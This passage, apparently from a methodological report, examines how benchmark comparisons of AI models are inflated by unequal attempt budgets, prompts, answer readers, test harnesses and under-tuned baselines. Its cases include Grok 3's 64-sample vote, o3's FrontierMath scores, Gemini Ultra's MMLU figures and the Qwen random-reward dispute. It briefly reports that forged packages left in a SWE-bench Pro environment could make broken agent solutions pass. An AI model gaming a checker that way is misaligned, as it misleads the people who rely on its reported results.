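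The Open-RS3 result shows how such causes can inflate an improvement claim. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Small LLMs*, Dang and Ngo (2025) trained this 1.5-billion-parameter model for $42. They reported that its AIME-24 score rose from 28.8% to 46.7%, above the 44.6% of OpenAI's o1-preview. The 28.8% for the starting model came from earlier papers. In the standardized runs, the starting model scored 31.15% and Open-RS3 scored 30.94%. The reported gain of 17.90 points therefore combines a loss of 0.21 points under shared conditions, 15.76 points from a higher reported score for Open-RS3 and 2.35 points from a lower reported score for the starting model.

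Extra attempts can't account for the 15.76 points, since Dang and Ngo counted only the first answer to each problem. Their score of 46.7% is 14 problems out of 30, while a model that averages 31% would solve about nine on average. A single run of that model has a standard error of up to 8.4 points from chance alone. Selection probably also raised the reported score. Dang and Ngo released three versions of their model, and the other two scored 30.0% on the same test. A separate replication, *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), also found no statistically significant improvement over the starting model.

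Extra computation had a much larger effect elsewhere in the standardized runs. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, has a "thinking" mode that makes it reason at length before answering. Turning this mode on raised its AIME-24 score from 21.9% to 72.4%, while the typical answer grew from about 8,900 tokens (words or parts of words) to 14,750. In that mode, it beat a 32-billion-parameter model that scored 69.1%.

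### When the untrained model catches up

Giving both models the same number of attempts removes one source of inflation, but the result still depends on the number chosen. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared RLVR-trained models with their base models, using the same prompt, sampling settings and number of attempts for both, up to 1,024 per problem.

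The trained models scored higher when each model had one attempt, but the base models overtook them on all the benchmarks as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about nine points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts. In another experiment, Yue and colleagues found that a model's pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while its pass@256 fell.

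A made-up example shows how the curves can cross. Suppose a base model solves each task with probability 0.1. Training raises that to 0.8 on half the tasks and lowers it to zero on the rest.

| Attempts (k) | Base model, pass@k | Trained model, pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 40% |
| 5 | 41% | 50% |
| 10 | 65% | 50% |
| 50 | 99% | 50% |

The trained model leads by 30 points at one attempt and trails by 49 points at fifty attempts. Both comparisons use matched budgets, so the value and even the sign of N\* − B\* depend on the budget.

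When k is large, a model may reach the right number through bad reasoning and a lucky guess. Yue and colleagues read each model's answers to the hardest problems it solved in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The base model produced at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model did for 23 of 25. The researchers found the same crossover on programming tasks, where passing every unit test by luck is nearly impossible.

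From this, Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR mostly helps a model find, in fewer attempts, solutions it could already reach. That is still an improvement for someone who asks once and needs a correct answer. The researchers use pass@k to find the limits of a model's ability, not to measure its practical usefulness. Their result undermines the stronger claim that training taught the model to solve problems it could not solve before.

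*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains why standard RLVR tends to stay within this limit. RLVR learns from the model's own successful attempts, so it has nothing to reinforce when every attempt at a problem fails. The paper argues that a curriculum can push past the limit, and tests this the same way, by checking whether previously unsolved problems become solvable with the same large number of attempts.

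Some gains remain when budgets are matched. Yue and colleagues found that distillation, which trains a small model on the reasoning of a stronger one, kept the distilled model ahead of its base model at every k they tested. DeepScaleR, an RLVR-trained model built on the same starting model as Open-RS3, was the only one of its group whose gains *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* found to be robust across benchmarks. Its gain on AIME-24 was 14.3 points in the scores Dang and Ngo compiled, and a smaller but still substantial 7.4 points in the runs by Tu and colleagues. DeepScaleR's typical answer was 40% shorter than the starting model's, so extra computation can't explain its lead.

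Even when two models get the same number of attempts, a comparison can also be unequal because one writes longer answers. Yue and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter distilled model that started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On AIME-24, Tu and colleagues found typical answers of about 13,600 tokens from the distilled model and 1,200 from the base model, so one attempt by the distilled model uses about as many tokens as eleven by the base model. Distillation still looks like a real gain because the distilled model kept its lead at hundreds of attempts, but a comparison at k = 1 alone wouldn't have established that.

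### Grok 3 and the 64-sample vote

In February 2025, the launch of xAI's flagship model, Grok 3, became part of a dispute over how many attempts models get at each question. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) reported that the model scored 93.3% on AIME 2025, which had come out a week earlier. xAI labelled the score "cons@64", meaning that the model answered each question 64 times and was graded on its most common answer.

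xAI compared Grok 3 with OpenAI's o3-mini at high effort, which scored 86.6%. According to Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy*, that score came from MathArena, which scores single attempts. xAI had also published single-attempt scores of 77.3% for Grok 3 and 82% for the smaller Grok 3 mini. Grok 3 led o3-mini by 6.7 points with the vote but trailed it by 9.3 points when each model had one attempt.

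LatestLY's *Grok 3 Benchmarks Misleading* reported that OpenAI employees objected and that xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin replied, "We just used the same method you guys used". OpenAI's chart for the 2024 competition had also used grey shading to show the results of 64-sample votes. But Data Phoenix argues that OpenAI used the shading for a different purpose, to show that o3-mini with one attempt beat its older o1 model even when o1 had the benefit of the vote. Giving the baseline extra attempts makes a gain look smaller, but xAI gave them to its new model, and its chart had no voting score for o3-mini on the 2025 competition.

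xAI can't fairly be accused of hiding the method, since it named the vote next to the score and published the single-attempt results as well. The problem was the comparison. An independent researcher later drew up a chart with 64-sample votes for nearly every model, according to Tech Edition. Even that chart matched only the number of attempts, and an attempt by one model can cost many times as much as an attempt by another.

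### The two o3 scores on FrontierMath

A similar argument followed two months later over two scores for one model, OpenAI's o3. Both scores were on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI created. When OpenAI previewed o3 in December 2024, the next-best model had solved 2% of the problems. Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised* quotes Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, as saying that o3 could exceed 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings". OpenAI released o3 on April 16, 2025, and the released model scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it.

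According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*, OpenAI's December results already included a lower bound that matched the lower score. OpenAI had therefore published both ends of the range, and the top end became the headline figure. The model's lead over the 2% baseline was about 23 points at the top end and eight at the bottom.

Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used more computation or better software around the model. The two companies also used different sets of problems, 180 for OpenAI and 290 for Epoch AI, and the model had changed. *Nobody's Perfect* reported that the ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested the preview version on its own puzzle benchmark, said every released version of o3 used less computation than the preview. More computation alone had raised the score on those puzzles from 75.7% at the standard level to 87.5%, according to The Decoder's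 *OpenAI unveils o3, its most advanced reasoning model yet*.

Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of the 15-point gap came from each cause. Results for o3-mini suggest that extra attempts may not have been the main cause. OpenAI reported that o3-mini at high effort solved over 32% of FrontierMath on the first attempt when prompted to use a Python tool. The same model at the same effort scored 11% with Epoch AI's software, as *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* points out. Access to the questions was a separate concern. OpenAI had commissioned the benchmark and, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, could see all the problems and solutions except for a holdout set of 50 questions.

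### How developers disclose effort and cost in late 2026

Developers now name effort levels more often than they did in early 2025. Onyx Digital Intelligence's *The table was honest* describes xAI's table for Grok 4.6, which compares Grok 4.6 High with Grok 4.5 High and two rival models on ten benchmarks. xAI says in a footnote that it used the best available score for each rival, regardless of who published it. Using those scores tends to understate xAI's own gain, the reverse of the Grok 3 comparison. Rivals had the top score on seven of the ten benchmarks. Reporting of effort levels is still uneven, as Maier's complaint about the missing level for Opus 5 shows.

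But effort labels do not measure computation. *The Mathematician's Assistant* (2025) lists costs for three models that MathArena had tested in 2025, all set to "high". OpenAI's o3 averaged 87.6% at a cost of 15.83, its smaller o4-mini averaged 87.4% at 1.97, and Grok 3 Mini averaged 79.9% at 0.32. o3 cost about fifty times as much as Grok 3 Mini, and about eight times as much as o4-mini for almost the same score.

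The label "pass@1" can be just as uninformative. A developer can build a vote into the test software, so that several agents work in parallel and their consensus counts as one attempt. *Understanding AI Benchmarks*, a guide to launch-day scores, describes this practice and notes that most benchmark reports leave out time and cost. A reader would then see a single-attempt score without knowing that it took many times the computation of a rival's single attempt.

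Outside testers have reported more than most launch pages do. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 3 Reasoning Beta* charts the company's index against cost per task and also gives the time per task and the total cost of running the index. Its entry for Opus 5.5 also includes the effort setting in the model's name. These details show a buyer what one configuration costs, but not how the score would change at half the cost, unless the tester has also run the model at a lower setting.

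### Plotting accuracy against budget

The most direct remedy is to test both systems at several budgets and publish the full curve of accuracy against attempts, tokens, time or money. Readers can then find the gap in accuracy at their own budget, or see how much less budget is now needed to reach a given score. If the curves cross, as Yue and colleagues found, a claim that one system is better needs to specify the budget.

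Tu and colleagues propose a minimum standard for RLVR papers that starts with such curves. Researchers would state the exact budget for the trained model and its baseline, plot accuracy against k under shared settings, and repeat the test with at least three random seeds, reporting the spread. They would also report refusal rates and measure whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy, because a model can raise its score by guessing where it used to decline. If a language model grades the answers, researchers would have to check how much the scores change when the grading prompt changes. They would also screen the benchmark for contamination and include at least one clean test set.

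Tu and colleagues also recommend summarising each curve by the area under it. This area is less sensitive than a single score to one convenient choice of k, but researchers can still influence it by choosing where the curve stops and whether the axis is linear or logarithmic. In the made-up example above, the area favours the trained model if the curve stops at five attempts and the base model if it continues to fifty. Reports should therefore show the curve next to any summary of it.

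The unit on the horizontal axis also affects the comparison. Counting attempts is easy but ignores the length of each answer. Counting tokens accounts for length, but a large model uses more computation per token than a small one. Buyers care about cost, but it depends on the seller's margins and changes with prices. For commercial models, cost per task is probably the best default because outsiders can measure it from their own bills. Papers that compare a model before and after further training can use tokens, since both versions cost the same per token.

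Testing at many budgets is expensive, particularly for agents that work for hours on each task, but a developer doesn't need a smooth curve of score against budget. Reporting three effort settings for each model, with the cost of each, would have been enough to show how widely o3-mini's AIME scores varied.

Developers could object that matched budgets penalise good engineering, because they hide the benefit to users when a system turns extra computation into better answers. This is a good argument when the extra computation is part of the product. According to Scientific American, xAI's Grok 4 scored 25.4% on Humanity's Last Exam by itself, 38.6% with tools and 44.4% as Grok 4 Heavy, a version that runs several agents. People who use Heavy get those agents, so 44.4% describes their system fairly. The next-best model, from Google, scored 26.9% with tools. Heavy led it by 17.5 points, of which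 5.8 came from running several agents instead of one.

The argument is weaker for a technique that works on any model. Anyone could have asked o3-mini each question 64 times and taken a vote, so the boost from voting was not an advantage of Grok 3. A curve of score against computation for each model, with voting allowed for both, would give a developer full credit for a system that keeps improving after the other levels off. It would also show customers when to stop paying for more computation, which can make results worse, as it did for Opus 5 at "max" effort.

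## Unequal prompts, answer readers and test software

In December 2023, Google announced Gemini Ultra, then its largest model, with a headline score of 90.0% on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects. On the launch page, Google compared this with 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4, the previous best. But GPT-4's prompt contained five worked examples, while Gemini Ultra wrote 32 chains of reasoning for each question. Google noted on the page that tests of earlier models had used "different prompting techniques".

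The technical report *Gemini* (2023) lets readers compare the models under the same methods. For the 90.0% score, Google's researchers used a new kind of vote. If enough of the 32 reasoning chains agreed, the system took their answer. Otherwise it used the answer the model gave without reasoning. The researchers set the threshold for agreement on a separate set of questions.

| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 | Gemini Ultra's lead |
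|---|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples | 83.7% | 86.4% | −2.7 |
| One answer, no reasoning | 84.0% | 84.2% | −0.2 |
| Vote among 32 chains | 85.0% | 87.3% | −2.3 |
| Vote among 32 chains, with the fallback | 90.0% | 87.3% | +2.7 |
| Launch page: fallback vote against five examples | 90.0% | 86.4% | +3.6 |

GPT-4 was ahead under three of the four shared methods. The fallback added five points to Gemini Ultra's score and nothing to GPT-4's. If five worked examples are the shared condition, the launch page's 3.6-point lead consists of a 2.7-point deficit (N\* − B\*) and a 6.3-point gain from the new method (*a*). If the fallback vote is the shared condition, Gemini Ultra was 2.7 points better, and GPT-4's older test lowered its score by 0.9 points (*u*). Both accounts are correct, but readers could not have worked out either one from the launch page.

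Other rows of the report's results table also mix methods. On DROP, a reading test, Gemini Ultra received a variable number of worked examples, while GPT-4 received three. On the MATH benchmark, Gemini Ultra scored 53.2%, which is 0.3 points above Google's own measurement of GPT-4 and 2.9 points above a GPT-4 score from an outside paper. Google printed both GPT-4 scores, so readers could see how much Gemini's lead depended on the source.

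### How far one model's score can move

A prompt may include worked examples or wrap the question in a chat template, the fixed markup that developers put around messages when training a model as an assistant. The temperature setting controls how random the choice of each word is, and top-p restricts that choice to the more likely words. An output limit cuts the answer off after a certain number of tokens. The answer reader then extracts the final answer from the text and checks it against the answer key.

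A strict answer reader can make a formatting habit look like a lack of ability. Suppose a model solves 70% of a set of problems but puts its answer in the required box only 80% of the time, whether or not the answer is right. A reader that checks only the box would score the model at 56%. Training it only to use the box would raise the score to 70%, which a paper could report as a 14-point gain in mathematics. A few worked examples in the prompt might have done the same, since they show the expected format. Short output limits have a similar effect, because a model that learns to write shorter answers will finish more of them.

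Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) measured several of these effects in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*. They found that across the published test conditions of 21 reasoning models, temperatures ranged from 0 to 0.7, length limits from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens, and the number of runs per score from 1 to 64. They then ran nine small open models 20 times each on three mathematics benchmarks, changing only the random seed, which determines the model's random choices.

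The paper reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across seeds, but the top of that range is hard to believe. If a model's answers to the 30 questions of AIME 2024 are independent, the standard deviation of its score can't exceed √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points. The figure of 15 may instead describe the distance between good and bad runs. In the paper's main results, most standard deviations are between 3 and 7 points on AIME 2024 and below 2 on the 500 problems of MATH-500. Still, a standard deviation of five points makes a single run on AIME nearly useless for detecting a small improvement.

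Varying the temperature between 0 and 1 changed average scores by up to 15 points, and varying top-p changed them by up to 8. One model's average on AIME 2024 varied by up to 8 points across five computing clusters with different hardware. Part of that spread is probably luck, because with ten runs per cluster and a standard deviation of 5 points, chance alone would separate the highest and lowest of five averages by about 3.7 points. Two testing packages, each with its own prompt templates and answer reader, gave one model the same score (26.6%) but gave another 22.2% and 17.7%. Those scores are averages of only three runs.

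Identical settings don't guarantee a fair test. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that models trained as assistants did best with a mathematics prompt inside their own chat template, whereas a base model that has never seen the template may do better with the bare question. They recommend finding the best temperature and top-p for each model, then keeping those settings across benchmarks. The test conditions are then shared in the sense that each model has an equal chance to do well, even if the settings differ.

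Some of the gains claimed for reinforcement learning remained when Hochlehnert and colleagues re-tested three models that other teams had trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model from Alibaba.

| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, untrained | 64.3% | 20.7% | 8.7% |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 76.9% | 22.7% | 10.7% |
| LIMR | 76.5% | 30.7% | 7.8% |
| Oat-Zero | 79.4% | 28.0% | 8.8% |
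| Qwen's own assistant version | 82.9% | 15.7% | 10.7% |

All three gained 12 to 15 points on MATH-500 over the untrained model, but none matched the assistant version that Qwen's developers had already released. The gains almost disappeared on the newer AIME 2025, which the researchers attribute to overfitting. Distillation from a stronger model produced larger gains on that test. OpenThinker, which was trained this way, scored 26.0%, up from 7.3% for the assistant model it started from.

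### The disputed Qwen baseline

The 64.3% in the first row of that table became central to a dispute over a much-discussed result. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards and reported a gain of 21.4 points on MATH-500, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. The untrained model scored 49.4% in their tests, about 15 points lower than in the standardized ones.

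Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025) examined this paper and six other popular papers on reinforcement learning. They compared each paper's score for the untrained model with scores from Qwen's official releases or from *A Sober Look*, which Prabhu had co-written. In most of the papers, the reported baseline was well below the comparison score. In several, even the trained model scored below the untrained model's comparison score. Chandak and colleagues suspected poor prompt formats, errors in reading answers, unsuitable temperatures and short output limits, though they were guessing at the cause in each paper.

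Replacing the baseline changes Shao and colleagues' result as follows.

| Training reward | Score after training | Gain over 49.4% | Gain over 64.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 70.8% | 21.4 | 6.5 |
| Correct | 78.5% | 29.1 | 14.2 |

Random rewards achieved 74% of the gain from correct rewards with the original baseline of 49.4%, and 46% with the higher baseline. The claim that random rewards nearly match correct ones therefore depends heavily on the original baseline. Random rewards still produce a gain with either baseline, as Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a summary of the paper, also points out.

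The table corrects only the untrained model's score, however. A reader of the critique objected that a better harness might also add 15 points to the trained model's score, which would leave the original gain intact. Chandak and his co-authors agreed that ideally someone should re-test every model under the same conditions. But as far as they knew, the papers had not released checkpoints (the saved weights of the trained models), so nobody outside could run that test. The reader concluded that the papers gave too little evidence for their claims, and the critique's evidence supports only that conclusion, not the stronger one that the claims were false. Chandak and colleagues also concede that some of their comparisons give the untrained model worked examples and the trained model none. They argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat a few examples, which are easy to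 add.

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated the training because the checkpoints were missing. They found that Qwen's official chat template sharply lowered the untrained model's score on MATH-500, and that training then raised the score to roughly what the untrained model reached without the template. They concluded that most of the apparent gain came from adapting to the format, which supports Chandak and colleagues in the case of this model.

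Wu and colleagues also found signs of contamination. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Meta's Llama3.1-8B. On newly generated arithmetic problems, random rewards brought no reliable improvement, while correct rewards did and took the model past what it could do before training.

Even 64.3% is not the untrained model's true score. In a follow-up to their paper, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, Shao and colleagues report that using meaningless placeholder text as the prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's performance by 19.4% and worked better than Qwen's default prompt or the one from *A Sober Look*. This weakens the case for any single baseline, including Shao and colleagues' own. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty answer checkers, still treats the cause of the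 random-reward gains as an open question, partly because the competing studies used different prompts.

### Epoch AI's check of developers' own scores

The research papers in this dispute came from small teams working quickly with open models. Large developers seem to report their own models' scores more accurately, at least on one benchmark. Epoch AI compared its own scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, with those published by eight developers, using the best model it had tested from each. Meta's score for Llama 4 Maverick was 2.8 points higher than Epoch AI's, the largest excess, while Mistral's score for Mistral Large was 2.7 points lower. None of the eight differences was statistically significant, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic overestimation is rare.

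The check had little power to detect small exaggerations. The standard errors were 2 to 3.2 points, so a score had to be off by 3.9 to 6.3 points, depending on the model, to count as significantly different. If a developer had inflated its score by three points, the check would have detected it 15% to 32% of the time.

Combining the results narrows the range a little. Mistral had not published a GPQA score, so Epoch AI used one from a third party that the company endorsed. Of the other seven scores, six were higher than Epoch AI's, and the average excess was 1.1 points. If the errors are independent, the standard error of that average is about one point. The data are therefore consistent with both honest reporting and an average exaggeration of up to about three points. They rule out 15-point discrepancies like those in the Qwen dispute as a general practice among these companies.

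Results from one model per developer are weak evidence about each company's other releases. GPQA is also easy to reproduce, because the model only has to choose an answer to each question. Tests that give a model tools and several hours of work leave many more choices to the tester.

Epoch AI checked developers' scores for their own models, but not the rival scores they published beside them. Both MMLU figures on the Gemini launch page appear in the technical report with their methods, and neither is false. Epoch AI would have found nothing wrong with them, even though GPT-4 scored higher than Gemini when both were prompted with five examples.

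### Harness effects in coding agents

A coding agent's harness gives the model its tools, returns their output, shortens the conversation when it grows too long and decides when to stop. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that on long tasks the harness often affects the score more than the choice among leading models does. They cite a SWE-bench Pro leaderboard on which six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other in a shared harness. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in that harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness. A competitor could have added 9.5 points to its reported improvement over Opus 4.5 by using the lower score as the baseline.

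Improving a harness can produce gains as large as those in many model launches. LangChain's *Improving Deep Agents with harness engineering* (2026) reports that the company raised its coding agent's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 52.8% to 66.5% without changing the model.

Some of the largest score gaps occur because the test software fails to read the answers. In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026) tested the open-source agent OpenClaw on 350 programming tasks, using the same model but connecting the agent to the tasks in two ways. The agent solved 19.3% of the tasks with a minimal connection and 71.2% with a complete one. The scoring software couldn't apply 69.1% of the code changes submitted through the minimal connection. A researcher who tested a rival's agent this way might conclude, wrongly but in good faith, that it couldn't program.

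Scoring software can also err in the agent's favour. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a repaired version of SWE-bench Pro, documents errors in both directions. The original checker failed 44 runs because it couldn't apply its hidden tests over a file the agent had edited, even though a correct solution required the edit. The original harness graded solutions in the same environment the agent had used, so forged software packages left there could make a broken solution pass. The new version grades each solution in a clean copy of the environment.

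### How large harness effects are after reruns

Most comparisons of harnesses run each one only once, so some of the measured differences are noise. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three harnesses and repeated many of the runs unchanged. On 45 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified, switching the harness changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, and rerunning the same harness also changed 13%. Switching the model changed 26%. On a larger set of 445 tasks, they could rule out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of twelve comparisons between harnesses.

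The choice of harness did affect some models' scores. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in the harness OpenCode than in Claude Code or mini-SWE-agent, a minimal open-source harness. The likely cause was the output limit. When a response hit the limit, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode did not. In OpenCode, 34 attempts ended at the limit, and 33 of them failed. When the limit was raised on the affected tasks, successful attempts rose from 86 to 99 out of 146, although a difference of that size could be chance. With another model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks, so OpenCode isn't always the worse harness.

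*SWE-Bench Pro V2* found a similar pattern with three open models in three harnesses. The gap between a model's best and worst harness was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling, the weakest of the three. These small effects conflict with Zhang and colleagues' argument, partly because the studies compared different things. The large gaps that Zhang and colleagues collected mostly involve older models, and many are between a basic harness and one that a company had tuned. Liu and Han used finished products and mostly newer models. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* is also so easy for strong models that the harness can make little difference to their scores.

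A harness matters more when it has to manage a limited context window. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) limited a model to 20,480 tokens of conversation. A harness that shortened old tool results and intervened when work stalled raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169.

Developers' own harnesses may give their models less of an advantage than buyers assume. Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, ran 80 private tasks in each developer's harness and in a neutral one. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.25 points lower in Anthropic's harness than in the neutral one, and GPT-5.5 scored 1.25 points higher in OpenAI's. Neither result is precise, and the interval for Opus 4.8 runs from −10 to +7.5 points. The Opus result also varied by type of task. Opus scored 9 points lower in Anthropic's harness on repository work and 23.7 points higher on programming contests, though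 Arjmandi chose that division after seeing the data.

The financial software company Ramp ran a similar comparison with more recent models. micjm's *Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (2026) finds in Ramp's results that the strongest models tended to lose least in a generic harness. The pattern is loose, since OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra lost 9.8 points while Meta's Muse Wonder, ranked almost level with it on Artificial Analysis's index, lost 0.8. But the figures include a reversal much like Gemini Ultra's. GPT-6.1 Terra led Claude Opus 5.5 by 70.4% to 67.8% in the developers' own harnesses but trailed it by 60.6% to 71.2% in the generic one.

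The computer that runs the agent can also change the score. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), Anthropic tested one Claude model in one harness under six limits on memory and processing power. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the model scored 6 points higher with no limits than with the strictest ones. Slightly looser limits mainly prevented crashes, but generous ones let the agent install large software packages and solve tasks it would otherwise have failed. On SWE-bench, five times the memory added 1.54 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about any lead below 3 points unless the test conditions are documented and matched. Several leads in the launch tables of September 2026 are smaller than that, including GPT-6 Astra's 2.1 points over Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

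### One harness for all, or each model in its own

Zhang and colleagues accept two designs for comparing models. Testers can run every model in the same harness, or they can test every model in several harnesses and report how much of the variation comes from each. The public DeepSWE leaderboard uses the first design. According to Epoch AI, which republishes its results, all current entries ran in mini-SWE-agent, with four complete runs each. The second design costs several times as much, but it shows whether the ranking depends on the harness.

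Keeping the same harness is an easy choice when the claim is that training improved a model, because the two versions usually work in the same way. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) keeps each benchmark's harness the same before and after training, so its reported gain on SWE-bench Pro, from 60.1% to 64.8%, can't come from a change of harness. The Qwen dispute is a reminder that even this design can favour the trained model if the shared prompt suits it better.

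When rival products are compared, a locked harness may put one model at a disadvantage that its customers would never face. A developer can reasonably test its model in the software it sells, provided the rivals also run in software that suits them. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, did roughly this for its Kimi K3 model on Terminal-Bench 2.1. According to the newsletter AI Realist, it tested K3 in its own harness and credited each competitor with its best score in any harness. K3 scored 88.3%, compared with 85.0% when Artificial Analysis ran it in a different harness. A buyer who plans to use Moonshot's software can rely on the higher figure, but one adding K3 to an existing system should expect something closer to the lower figure and compare it with rivals' scores from that same harness.

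## Under-tuned rivals and missing simple methods

A comparison can become unfair while researchers are still building the systems, before prompts and test harnesses affect the scores. They may search at length for settings that suit the new method but run the older one once with its defaults, which adds to both *a* and *u* in the decomposition. A paper can also leave out a simple method that would have worked just as well.

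### One hundred trials against one

Most training methods have settings that researchers must choose before training starts. The learning rate, for example, controls how much each training step changes the model, and weight decay shrinks the model's weights slightly at every step. To tune a method, researchers decide which settings to vary, pick a range of values for each, and train a model with each of several combinations, counting each combination as one trial. They score every model on validation data, which they keep separate from the final test, and adopt the settings that scored best.

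Suppose two methods are equally good. With settings drawn at random from the search range, each scores 70 points on average, with a standard deviation of 2. If the scores are normally distributed, the expected best score in n trials is 70 + 2m(n). As in the earlier calculation about choosing among published scores, m(n) is the expected highest of n standard normal draws.

| Trials | Expected best score | Shortfall against 100 trials |
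|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 72.3 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 73.1 | 1.9 |
| 50 | 74.5 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 75.0 | 0 |

A paper that gave the new method 100 tuning trials and the old method one would report a five-point gain between equal methods. The 75.0 is mostly real, unlike a lucky score, and anyone who uses the same settings should get close to it. The mistake is crediting the method with a gain that came from the search. In practice the gap may be smaller, because a default setting is often better than a random one. Giving the old method ten trials would remove about three of the five points if the search range included good values.

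Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed that researchers report the expected best score for every number of trials, which they can calculate from trials they have already run. Let F(v) be the share of trials that scored v or less, and G(v) the share that scored strictly less than v. As with the highest of K draws earlier, the best of n independent trials scores v or less with probability F(v)^n. The expected best score is therefore

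E(n) = Σ v [F(v)^n − G(v)^n]

where the sum runs over the observed scores. If four trials scored 60, 70, 74 and 80, the expected best score is 71 for one trial and 75 for two.

Dodge and colleagues ran 50 tuning trials each of logistic regression, a simple statistical method, and a neural network on a task of sorting sentences into five grades of sentiment. Logistic regression had the higher expected score with fewer than ten trials, and the neural network had the higher one with more, so researchers could accurately report either method as better, depending on how many trials they ran.

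*Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) shows that the formula is biased and tends to give scores that are too low, because it allows the same trial to be drawn twice. In the example above, the expected best of two different trials is 76.3, not 75.

Giving both methods the same number of trials can still favour the one that is easier to tune. Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, trained 1,024 models in each of three scenarios. They found that near the best settings, the loss (the model's error) rises roughly with the square of the distance from those settings. So, apart from noise, the chance that a random trial comes within ε of the lowest possible loss is proportional to ε^(d/2), where d is the effective number of settings. Halving the remaining gap takes about 2^(d/2) times as many trials, which is twice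 as many for a method with two effective settings and eight times as many for a method with six.

### A re-test of faster training methods

An optimizer is the procedure that updates a model's weights during training. AdamW has long been the standard optimizer for language models, but many papers claim that a new one trains them 1.4 to 2 times as fast. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tested ten alternatives against a carefully tuned AdamW on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters.

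Several of the earlier papers trained AdamW with settings from the 2020 GPT-3 recipe. Tuning only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast for a model with 100 million parameters, so the old learning rate alone could account for a claimed twofold speed-up.

Wen and colleagues tuned every optimizer in stages. On the smaller models, they varied one setting at a time, kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until no change did. They then re-tuned only the settings whose best values had shifted with the size of the model or the amount of text. For the largest models, they predicted the settings with a formula fitted to the earlier results. They calculated each speed-up by estimating how much text AdamW would need to reach the other optimizer's final loss and dividing that by the amount the other optimizer had used.

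No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and at 1.2 billion parameters the speed-ups fell to about 1.1 times. That small advantage did not show up in the largest models' benchmark scores. Muon, one of the best new optimizers, averaged 66.98% on ten benchmarks, compared with 67.15% for AdamW. The 1.4-times speed-up originally reported for the optimizer Soap, whose developers had tuned AdamW separately, was the claim closest to the re-test results.

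Using the same settings for every optimizer would not have solved the problem, because the best weight decay was about 0.6 for Lion, another of the ten, and about 0.1 for AdamW. A search that stopped at 0.2 would find AdamW's best value but miss Lion's. The developers of Sophia, another optimizer, did tune AdamW's learning rate, but their software did not fully shuffle the training data, so the rate they found was much lower than the best one for shuffled data. In the re-test, Sophia gave no significant speed-up on models below 0.5 billion parameters.

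### Replies to the re-test

The re-test may have under-tuned the new optimizers at large sizes. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, tuned each optimizer on a model with 190 million parameters, then scaled its learning rate and weight decay by rules derived for that optimizer. Muon stayed about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW up to 1.4 billion parameters. When they scaled Muon's settings by a rule that suits AdamW, Muon was less than 1.1 times as efficient as AdamW at the largest size, close to what Wen and colleagues had found.

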